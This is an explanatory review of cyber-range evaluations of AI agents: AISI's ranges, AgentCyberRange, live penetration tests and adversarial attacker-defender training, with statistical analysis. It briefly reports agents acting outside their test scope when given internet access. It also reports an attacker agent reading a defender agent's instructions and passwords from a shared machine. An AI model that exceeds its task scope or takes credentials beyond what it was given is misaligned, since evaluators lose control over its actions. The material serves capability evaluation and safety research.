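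The price of a run varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two of which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older.

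Cheap models could still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $c/p$ on average. A model that cost $1.19 a run and succeeded once in 20 attempts would cost about $24 per success, less than a single run of Opus. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true on The Last Ones because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, the first few failures might lead defenders to block the attacker's entry point.

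In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The Decoder reported that by July the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, so AISI needed a harder range.

### Zero Energy

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate Windows account systems for the main company, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the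 machines.

Zero Energy differs from AISI's earlier ranges mainly in that nobody planted a way in. The designers of The Last Ones had arranged a series of weaknesses that led to the target, so they knew a solution existed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy tests whether models can find and exploit a route on their own in a network that designers had tried to secure. Without a planned route, there is no list of steps to count, so the score is whether the model reaches the goal, which was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. A model proved that it had done so by recovering the main administrator's password in scrambled form. The models received no guidance beyond this objective.

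AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

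Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is $p^{12}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

The true success rate is therefore above about 78% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 70%, twelve straight successes would happen 1.4% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 completed runs give a lower limit of 76%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the model's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the limit to 66%.

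These limits apply only to Zero Energy, because twelve runs on one network don't measure how much the success rate varies between networks.

The range was also easier to attack than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got past that outer layer. Some readers may think the mistake makes the test more realistic, since real networks are often misconfigured.

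Several other conditions favoured the attacker. The security software worked automatically, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November.

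In some ways, Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real company, because it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A larger network would offer more ways in but take longer to explore, so the success rate on a typical company's network could be higher or lower.

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the results don't apply to the public versions while those safeguards are working.

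If all three models had the same access, these conditions affect the comparison between them less than they affect the success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. This suggests that Zero Energy was considerably harder, even with the mistake in the router's settings, and that the newer models were much better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

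AISI also considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides direct evidence of the second ability, but from only one small network.

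### AgentCyberRange

AISI runs its ranges itself, whereas *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a set of ranges that anyone can download. A team from Fudan University in Shanghai published it in June 2026. The test has two parts. In the first, the agent attacks 15 real web applications with a total of 110 vulnerabilities. Some of these were previously unknown, some were already public, and the researchers added others themselves. In the second, the agent starts with an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks, which together have 156 internal machines, and tries to spread through it.

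The software that runs the tests is called CAGE but is unrelated to the CAGE challenges. It gives every agent the same instructions and step limit, resets the range between runs, and checks an agent's claims of success against evidence from the machines.

The difficulty depends on how much the agent knows at the start:

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
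| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also the layout of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of vulnerability on each page | Also which known vulnerabilities are present, with hints |

These levels help show why an agent failed. If it succeeds only when it knows which page is vulnerable, its main problem is finding flaws. If it fails even with that information, it can't exploit them.

Of the six systems Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best on both the web and network tasks. It succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more hints, those rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The added hints roughly doubled its score on the web tasks, so without them it had missed many flaws that it could exploit.

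The same model had completed the whole of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which may seem hard to reconcile with a score of 16.1%. But the web test counts every vulnerability, whereas an intruder often needs only one. The 15 applications have about seven vulnerabilities each. If an agent had a 16.1% chance of exploiting each one, independently of the others, it would exploit at least one of the seven about 71% of the time:

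$$1 - (1-0.161)^7 \approx 0.71.$$

The real figure is probably lower, because an agent tends to find the easy flaws in some applications and nothing in others. Many flaws also don't let an intruder into the internal network. Even so, a low share of vulnerabilities found doesn't mean a network is safe.

A fixed list of vulnerabilities can also make an agent's score too low. The systems found real flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Although the range was artificial, the ComfyUI flaw is present on every computer with the same version of the program.

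Some of the company networks contain decoys, antivirus software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences, but they also triggered decoys and left signs that a defender could notice. Their results varied between runs, and they often failed partway through a series of steps. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

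That conclusion applies to the models available in June 2026. Stronger ones have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores are now useful mainly as a baseline.

### Tests on live networks

Testing on a live network removes the need to simulate a real organisation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten human professionals with AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The agents were six existing ones and ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold for running several agents together. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. AI agents made more false reports than people did and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

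This is good evidence that agents can find weaknesses outside an artificial range. The network was about 400 times the size of The Last Ones, and nobody had planted anything for the agents to find. However, the participants were looking for separate vulnerabilities and didn't have to take over the whole network. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have stopped, so the test was no better than AISI's ranges for evaluating agents against active defenders.

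A live test has disadvantages of its own. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contains, so testers can't calculate what share an agent missed. The owner should fix whatever the participants find, so a later model can't take the same test. Testers also have to stop an agent before it damages anything, whereas on a range they can let it continue and then reset the machines.

Organisations can test their own systems more privately. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used advanced models to look for misconfigurations on its research platform. A firm that did the same could compare the results with those from a range that imitates its network. If the models found many serious problems on the live network but few on the range, the range would have too few flaws to be realistic.

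### Internet access

A human attacker can look up documentation and download tools during an attack. Cutting a model off from the internet may therefore make it seem less capable than it is. AISI used to allow open internet access for this reason, and because it was a simple way to give agents the tools they needed. In July 2026, AISI found that agents with open access had acted outside the test, as its *Incident Report* describes.

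AISI announced several changes to the design of its ranges and tests:

- Evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default.
- Detailed network controls will restrict what an agent can reach from a range.
- Monitoring will run during the test and will be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers will assume that an agent may try to exceed its task, and will limit in advance what it could do.
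- Extra checks will confirm that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

These controls may reduce realism less than it seems. A range can hold its own copies of common tools and documentation, so an agent can download them without connecting to anything outside the range. This doesn't help an agent that needs something the designers didn't think to include. Testers could measure how much that matters by comparing agents' scores when they have only local copies with their scores when they have wider, closely monitored access.

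Checking that a task is solvable is harder in a range like Zero Energy, because its designers deliberately didn't create a route to the target. They can still confirm that this target exists, that the agent can reach the network and that the scoring program recognises a success. If every model fails, they can't be sure whether the network is secure or too difficult for those models.

Open access also weakens any test whose solution is online, because an agent can simply look it up.

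### Publishing ranges or keeping them private

The main argument for publishing a range is that other people can check the results. Outsiders found the faults in the DARPA recordings only because they could download the recordings, and a mistake like the one in Zero Energy's router could go unnoticed for years on a range that few people have examined. Publication also lets researchers compare models that the original testers haven't tried. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by December 2026, though it expected to test other companies' models later. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that without open ranges, researchers don't routinely test new models on realistic attacks and may notice a dangerous ability too late.

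An important argument against publication is that the range, or other people's solutions to it, may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can really solve 30% of a set of tasks, but has memorised solutions to half of them. It will score 65%: all of the memorised half and 30% of the rest. In general, if a share $\lambda$ of the solutions has leaked and the model's real success rate is $p$, the score is

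$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)p.$$

A published test can also become too easy without any leak. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the published version of ExploitBench, a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so we can't tell from the two scores how much leaked. In either case, anyone who saw only the 100% would have overestimated how well the model handles new vulnerabilities.

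Publishing a range creates another problem when its tests use previously unknown vulnerabilities. If the software's makers haven't fixed them, attackers can use the range to learn how to break into real systems. Once they are fixed, the vulnerabilities are no longer unknown, and later models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A public range can therefore properly test models on unknown vulnerabilities only for a short time.

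Attackers could also use a published range to train their own agents. They could start with a downloadable model and run it through the range thousands of times, using the program that automatically confirms success to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The cost of running real software limits how much training they can do, but an attacker who saved five months of design work would have more to spend on computing.

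How much a published range would help attackers depends on what they already have. Security students have long had access to practice networks with known weaknesses, so one more simple range adds little. A realistic copy of a well-protected company network, with a reliable scoring program, would be more useful to attackers. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for Zero Energy than for The Last Ones.

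Testers can get some of the benefits of publishing a range without releasing it. They can publish its design and selected records of what each model did, and let a few outside researchers inspect it. They can also run other people's agents on the range, just as organisers of machine learning contests run entrants' models on secret test data. Outsiders would still need to trust the testers more than if they had the range themselves, but less than they do now.

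Another option is to release a range once the best models solve it reliably, since it can no longer distinguish between them. But it could still help people improve weaker models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Releasing a range as soon as the leading models solved it would let developers of downloadable models use it to improve their models while those models were still catching up.

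### Generating ranges automatically

A program that builds a new range for each test could let researchers replicate tests without relying on one secret network. The designers specify what the range should contain, such as three subnets, a file server and a ten-step attack route. The program then chooses a layout, places accounts and weaknesses on the machines, and builds the network from virtual machines. Finally, a script follows the intended route to confirm that it works.

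Randomizing the environment is a well-established technique in teaching. In 2017, Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues described SecGen, a program that creates virtual machines with randomly chosen vulnerabilities so that students can't copy each other's answers. CAGE 4 similarly changes its simulated network between episodes.

For tests of language models, the designers could publish the program that generates the ranges but keep the official test's random seeds secret. Other researchers could then generate their own ranges and see whether they got similar average scores, and a leaked solution to one range wouldn't solve the next. Twelve runs could also cover 12 different networks instead of one.

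Automatic generation solves only part of the problem because the ranges can be less varied than their number suggests. For example, a program that chooses from six ways into the network, five ways to gain administrator rights, four ways to move between machines and ten layouts could produce 1,200 different ranges. But an agent that has mastered those 15 techniques is prepared for all 1,200, and a model could learn the techniques from published examples. The designers would have to keep adding new weaknesses, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench.

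The program also plants every attack route it records, so its ranges resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy. It could instead generate networks with no intended weaknesses, but then a script couldn't confirm that a solution existed, and human experts would have to review each design. Such reviews are a large part of why Zero Energy was slow to build. A public generator would also give attackers an unlimited supply of practice networks, so its owners might need to restrict access to the most realistic components.

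## Testing attackers and defenders against each other

In a real intrusion, attackers and defenders can change their plans in response to each other, but most tests put one side against an opponent that hardly reacts. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, only some of AgentCyberRange's networks contain decoys, and the attackers in the CAGE challenges follow scripts.

Let $J(b,r)$ be the average return of defender $b$ against attacker $r$. A test against one script $r_0$ estimates $J(b,r_0)$. An attacker who can study the defender will choose whichever $r$ hurts it most, and

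$$\min_{r} J(b,r) \le J(b,r_0).$$

A defender's score against the script is therefore only an upper limit on its score against a worst-case attacker. When Rice and colleagues rewrote the CAGE 4 script by hand, two leading defenders lost about six times as many points as they had against the original.

A defender trained against a single scripted attacker learns the script's behavior as if it were a property of the network. McFadden and colleagues point out that a Markov decision process assumes fixed rules for how the network changes, an assumption that adaptive attackers violate.

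### Kinds of opponent

| Opponent | How it chooses its actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Follows the same script in every episode | B-line in CAGE 2 |
| Randomised | Draws its choices from fixed probabilities | An attacker that Mujtaba and colleagues built, which switches between two sets of targets with probability 0.5 |
| Learning | Trains against the defender and repeats what works | A reinforcement learning attacker trained on one particular defender |
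| Language model | Reads the results so far and writes the next command or a whole plan | The attackers on AISI's ranges |

These categories overlap. A learning attacker stops changing once its training ends, so during the test it is a fixed or randomised opponent, though one tailored to the defender. A language model can adapt during a run without changing its parameters, because its input includes the results of its earlier commands. A randomised attacker is harder to predict, but a defender can still learn the probabilities.

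### Attackers trained on a particular defender

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) builds an attacker from three language models. The first summarises the logs of earlier attacks, the second proposes a strategy, and the third turns the strategy into a program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. Only the second model is trained. It proposes strategies in groups of eight and becomes more likely to repeat those that did better than their group's average. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender.

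They also trained an ordinary reinforcement learning attacker for comparison. The table shows the defenders' average returns in CAGE 4, from three runs of 500 episodes each:

| Defender | Standard script | Ordinary learning attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| MARL, a simpler team of learners | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
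| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |

On average, Trident increased the defenders' losses by 628%. This average of percentages gives the most weight to defenders that started with small losses. The last defender in the table lost more points than any other, but its loss grew by only 138%.

That defender looked much better against the ordinary learning attacker than against the standard script. A learning attacker is therefore not always a hard test, and testers should report how it compares with the script. Trident is also not always more damaging than the ordinary attacker. In Cyberwheel, the defender's return fell from 4,575 to 36 against Trident and to −66 against the ordinary attacker.

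Learning may not be necessary to find some weaknesses. The script that Rice and colleagues wrote in Trident's format for attack plans lowered H-MARL Expert's score almost as much as Trident did. It lowered KEEP's score only about half as much as Trident did, though the two groups tested different trained copies of KEEP.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) describes an adaptive attacker for testing security orchestration, automation and response systems, which firms use to handle alerts automatically. The experiments, however, tested a research defender, H-MARL Expert, in CAGE 4. A language model sets the attacker's goal every 20 steps or after a failed action, and a small reinforcement learning agent chooses the action at every step. The agent is rewarded for progress through the attack and for following the language model's plan. In some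 versions, the language model also writes notes after each episode on what worked.

They ran each attacker for 200 episodes and counted those in which it broke into at least one machine:

| Attacker | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 with reinforcement learning | 200 (100%) |
| The same, with notes | 199 (99.5%) |
| Foundation-Sec, a security model, with reinforcement learning | 188 (94%) |
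| The same, with notes | 182 (91%) |
| QwQ-32B, the best of 14 language models working alone | 60 (30%) |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 |

The notes cut the number of exploits and other attack actions the Qwen3 attacker used in the 200 episodes from 3,559 to 541.

The combined attacker clearly beat the baselines, but the baselines were weak. One of them, an agent that used only reinforcement learning, repeated a single scanning action almost all the time. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rewards for the combined attacker and did not tune them for this baseline.

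Breaking into one machine in 500 steps is also a weak test of an attacker. Shaikh and colleagues give no result for the standard CAGE 4 script, which may well pass it too. Rice and colleagues found that against KEEP, the script had access to about 19% of the defended machines, averaged across steps. The study by Shaikh and colleagues therefore shows that the combined attacker can get past H-MARL, but not that it is more dangerous than the standard script. The US Military Academy and DARPA helped fund the study.

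### Language-model defenders on cyber ranges

Both of those studies trained an attacker against a defender that could no longer learn. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used language models as both attacker and defender on networks of real software. They first ran an attacker based on Anthropic's Claude models on ranges without active defenders, where its success rates were between 41% and 100%. The lowest rate was on MHBench, an open-source set of ranges, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 flags (hidden pieces of data that prove access) across eight networks. The attacker also fully solved a two-machine practice network and took over the Windows domains in two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES.

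The researchers then added defenders that could read logs and network traffic, add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. In the professional exercises, the defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover the internal network.

On MHBench, sessions lasted an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker, and either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller one, defended. The results were almost identical for the two defending models:

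| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent managing all machines | 0 | 0 |

On the larger network, the defenders prevented every capture with firewall rules that made all the servers unreachable. The test didn't measure whether legitimate users could still work, so the defenders got full marks even though they may have caused a complete outage. A defender that passed this test would still need to be tested on a network with users.

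The professional exercises had no flags, so the researchers counted machines over which the attacker gained full control:

| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: company network | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| A | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| B: hospital group and government agency | None | About 48 h in total | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
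| B | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| B | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In exercise A, the Opus defender changed the domain's passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the logs of the defender's commands. Alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but it changed no passwords and eventually locked itself out.

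Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from exercise A, where the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 without a defender. The range leaves out alias2-mini's failure in that exercise and the single-machine defences on MHBench, which let the attacker capture 60% to 70% of the flags.

Each defending model had only one run per exercise, so the comparisons are fragile. An earlier undefended session of exercise A had also ended with six machines taken, partly because some workstations crashed. In exercise B, the defended runs were far shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed without a defender. The attacker had taken three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, but took none in seven hours against the Opus defender. This is some evidence that the defender helped.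 But the attacker also took none against alias2-mini, which had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. The researchers attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already on the network.

The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the tests probably overstate how easily the defenders would detect a careful intruder. In one early run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, from a computer the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

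Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. The other three work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies could benefit from demand for such tests.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with defenders will stay difficult as AI improves, because both sides can use the better models. But this would also make scores harder to interpret, since a weak attacker and a strong one could each win half their games against defenders of similar skill to their own. To measure progress, testers need to keep some older opponents and run new models against them.

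### When there is no best defender

Suppose three defenders each play three attackers. One defender relies on decoys, one restores suspicious machines and one blocks connections. The direct attacker heads for the payroll server, the sweeping attacker takes over each subnet on the way, and the patient attacker acts rarely and avoids decoys. These invented figures are the percentages of episodes in which the defender keeps the attacker off the server:

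| Defender | Direct | Sweeping | Patient | Equal average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 90 | 60 | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Restores | 35 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 35 |
| Blocks | 55 | 20 | 75 | 50 | 20 |

Each defender is the best against one attacker and the worst against another. The decoy defender has the highest average when all attacker types are weighted equally, and the restoring defender has the best worst-case score. If a firm expects 60% of its attackers to be patient and 20% to be of each of the other two types, the weighted averages are 39 for decoys, 48 for restoring and 60 for blocking. A tester could therefore make any of the three defenders look best by publishing only one of these summaries.

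Testers should therefore publish all nine rates and the number of episodes behind each. With 100 episodes per pairing, each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Testers should also name the attacker that produced the worst case, and state how much weight each attacker has in the average and why. The worst case covers only the attackers tested, so a fourth attacker could lower it.

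A firm could also choose a defender at random for each episode. If it uses decoys 16% of the time, restoring 49% and blocking 35%, it wins about 51% of episodes against every attacker in the table. With a single defender, it can guarantee winning no more than 35% of episodes. Choosing at random works only if the attacker can't tell which defender is running before choosing a strategy.

Real rankings sometimes change in this way. In CAGE 2, Agent 14 did much better than Agent 16 against B-line but much worse against Meander. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), a follow-up from Shaikh's group, compared two attacker designs, one built from reinforcement learning agents and the other from language models. The design that did better in CAGE 4 did worse in Cyberwheel. But a new opponent doesn't always change the order. The four CAGE 4 defenders in the Trident experiment ranked the same against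 Trident as against the standard script, although their losses against Trident were far larger.

### Training both sides together

In joint training, the red and blue agents both learn from playing each other. The simplest method is to train a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender, and so on. This can cycle through the same strategies repeatedly. In the invented table, the best reply to decoys is the patient attacker, and the best reply to the patient attacker is blocking. The sweeping attacker beats blocking, restoring beats the sweeping attacker, and the direct attacker beats restoring. The best reply to the direct attacker is decoys, the strategy that training started with.

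A method called policy-space response oracles avoids this by keeping the earlier agents. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe three steps that the method repeats:

1. Run every defender in the pool against every attacker to fill in a table of results.
2. Find an equilibrium, which is a pair of random mixtures, one for each side, such that neither side can gain by changing its own.
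3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, and add both to the pools.

Training can stop when neither new agent does better than the existing mixture. The remaining weakness is called exploitability, which is the most that either side could gain by changing its strategy while the other side keeps its own. If the firm always uses decoys and the attacker is always direct, the attacker wins 10% of the time but could win 85% of the time by becoming patient, so the exploitability is 75 percentage points.

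Filling in the table for 20 defenders and 20 attackers means simulating 400 pairs, or 40,000 episodes at 100 episodes per pair. Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the other results. They prove that prediction errors don't make the equilibrium wrong once every agent has played each opponent that the equilibrium uses. If the equilibrium uses three agents from each pool of 20, that takes 111 pairs instead of 400. In two cyber defence simulators, their method produced the least exploitable mixtures when few simulations were allowed. The proof covers only agents already in the pools, so a new kind of attacker could still find a weakness.

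Training a defender to counter a particular attacker can also fail. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against their rewritten attacker, using three random seeds. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, small compared with KEEP's loss of about 1,100. Against a milder version of that attacker, one retrained defender gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124.

### Opponents from outside the training

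Agents that train together may become expert at beating each other without learning to handle real attackers. If a simulator's attacker always scans a machine before breaking in, the defender can learn to wait for a scan, and the attacker can learn to time its scans better. Both keep improving, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need to scan. Adding more agents to the training pool doesn't fix this if the simulator doesn't let attackers use stolen passwords.

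One remedy is to hold some opponents out of training and use them only for testing. McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE experiment, described earlier, shows that this can expose a defender that has learned to beat only one script. Joint training may also help against unfamiliar attacks, but the evidence comes from language models defending against hostile text. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that defenders trained with a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests and improved more than defenders trained with attackers that did not learn. On a network, held-out attackers limited to the simulator's list of actions would still not test the defender against the intruder with the stolen password.

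Human attackers can try things the designers didn't think of. In the experiments described earlier, people defended against an automated attacker in the Swedish range, and people and AI agents both searched for vulnerabilities on the university network. Neither experiment tested a trained defender against human attackers. Such a test would be expensive to repeat, and ten attempts would leave as much uncertainty about the success rate as AISI's ten runs did. Testers could use people to discover new attacks, then script those attacks and run them many times.

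A recording of a real attack is realistic, but it can't react to a defender. Testers can use the recording to write a simulated attacker that follows the same steps and tries alternatives when the defender blocks one. Cyberwheel bases its attack actions on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real intrusions. This makes the individual actions more realistic, but the catalogue doesn't show how long an intruder waited between steps or what the intruder did after a setback. That information is in the victims' telemetry. With records of enough intrusions, testers could train defenders against attackers built from the earlier intrusions and test them against attackers built from the later ones.
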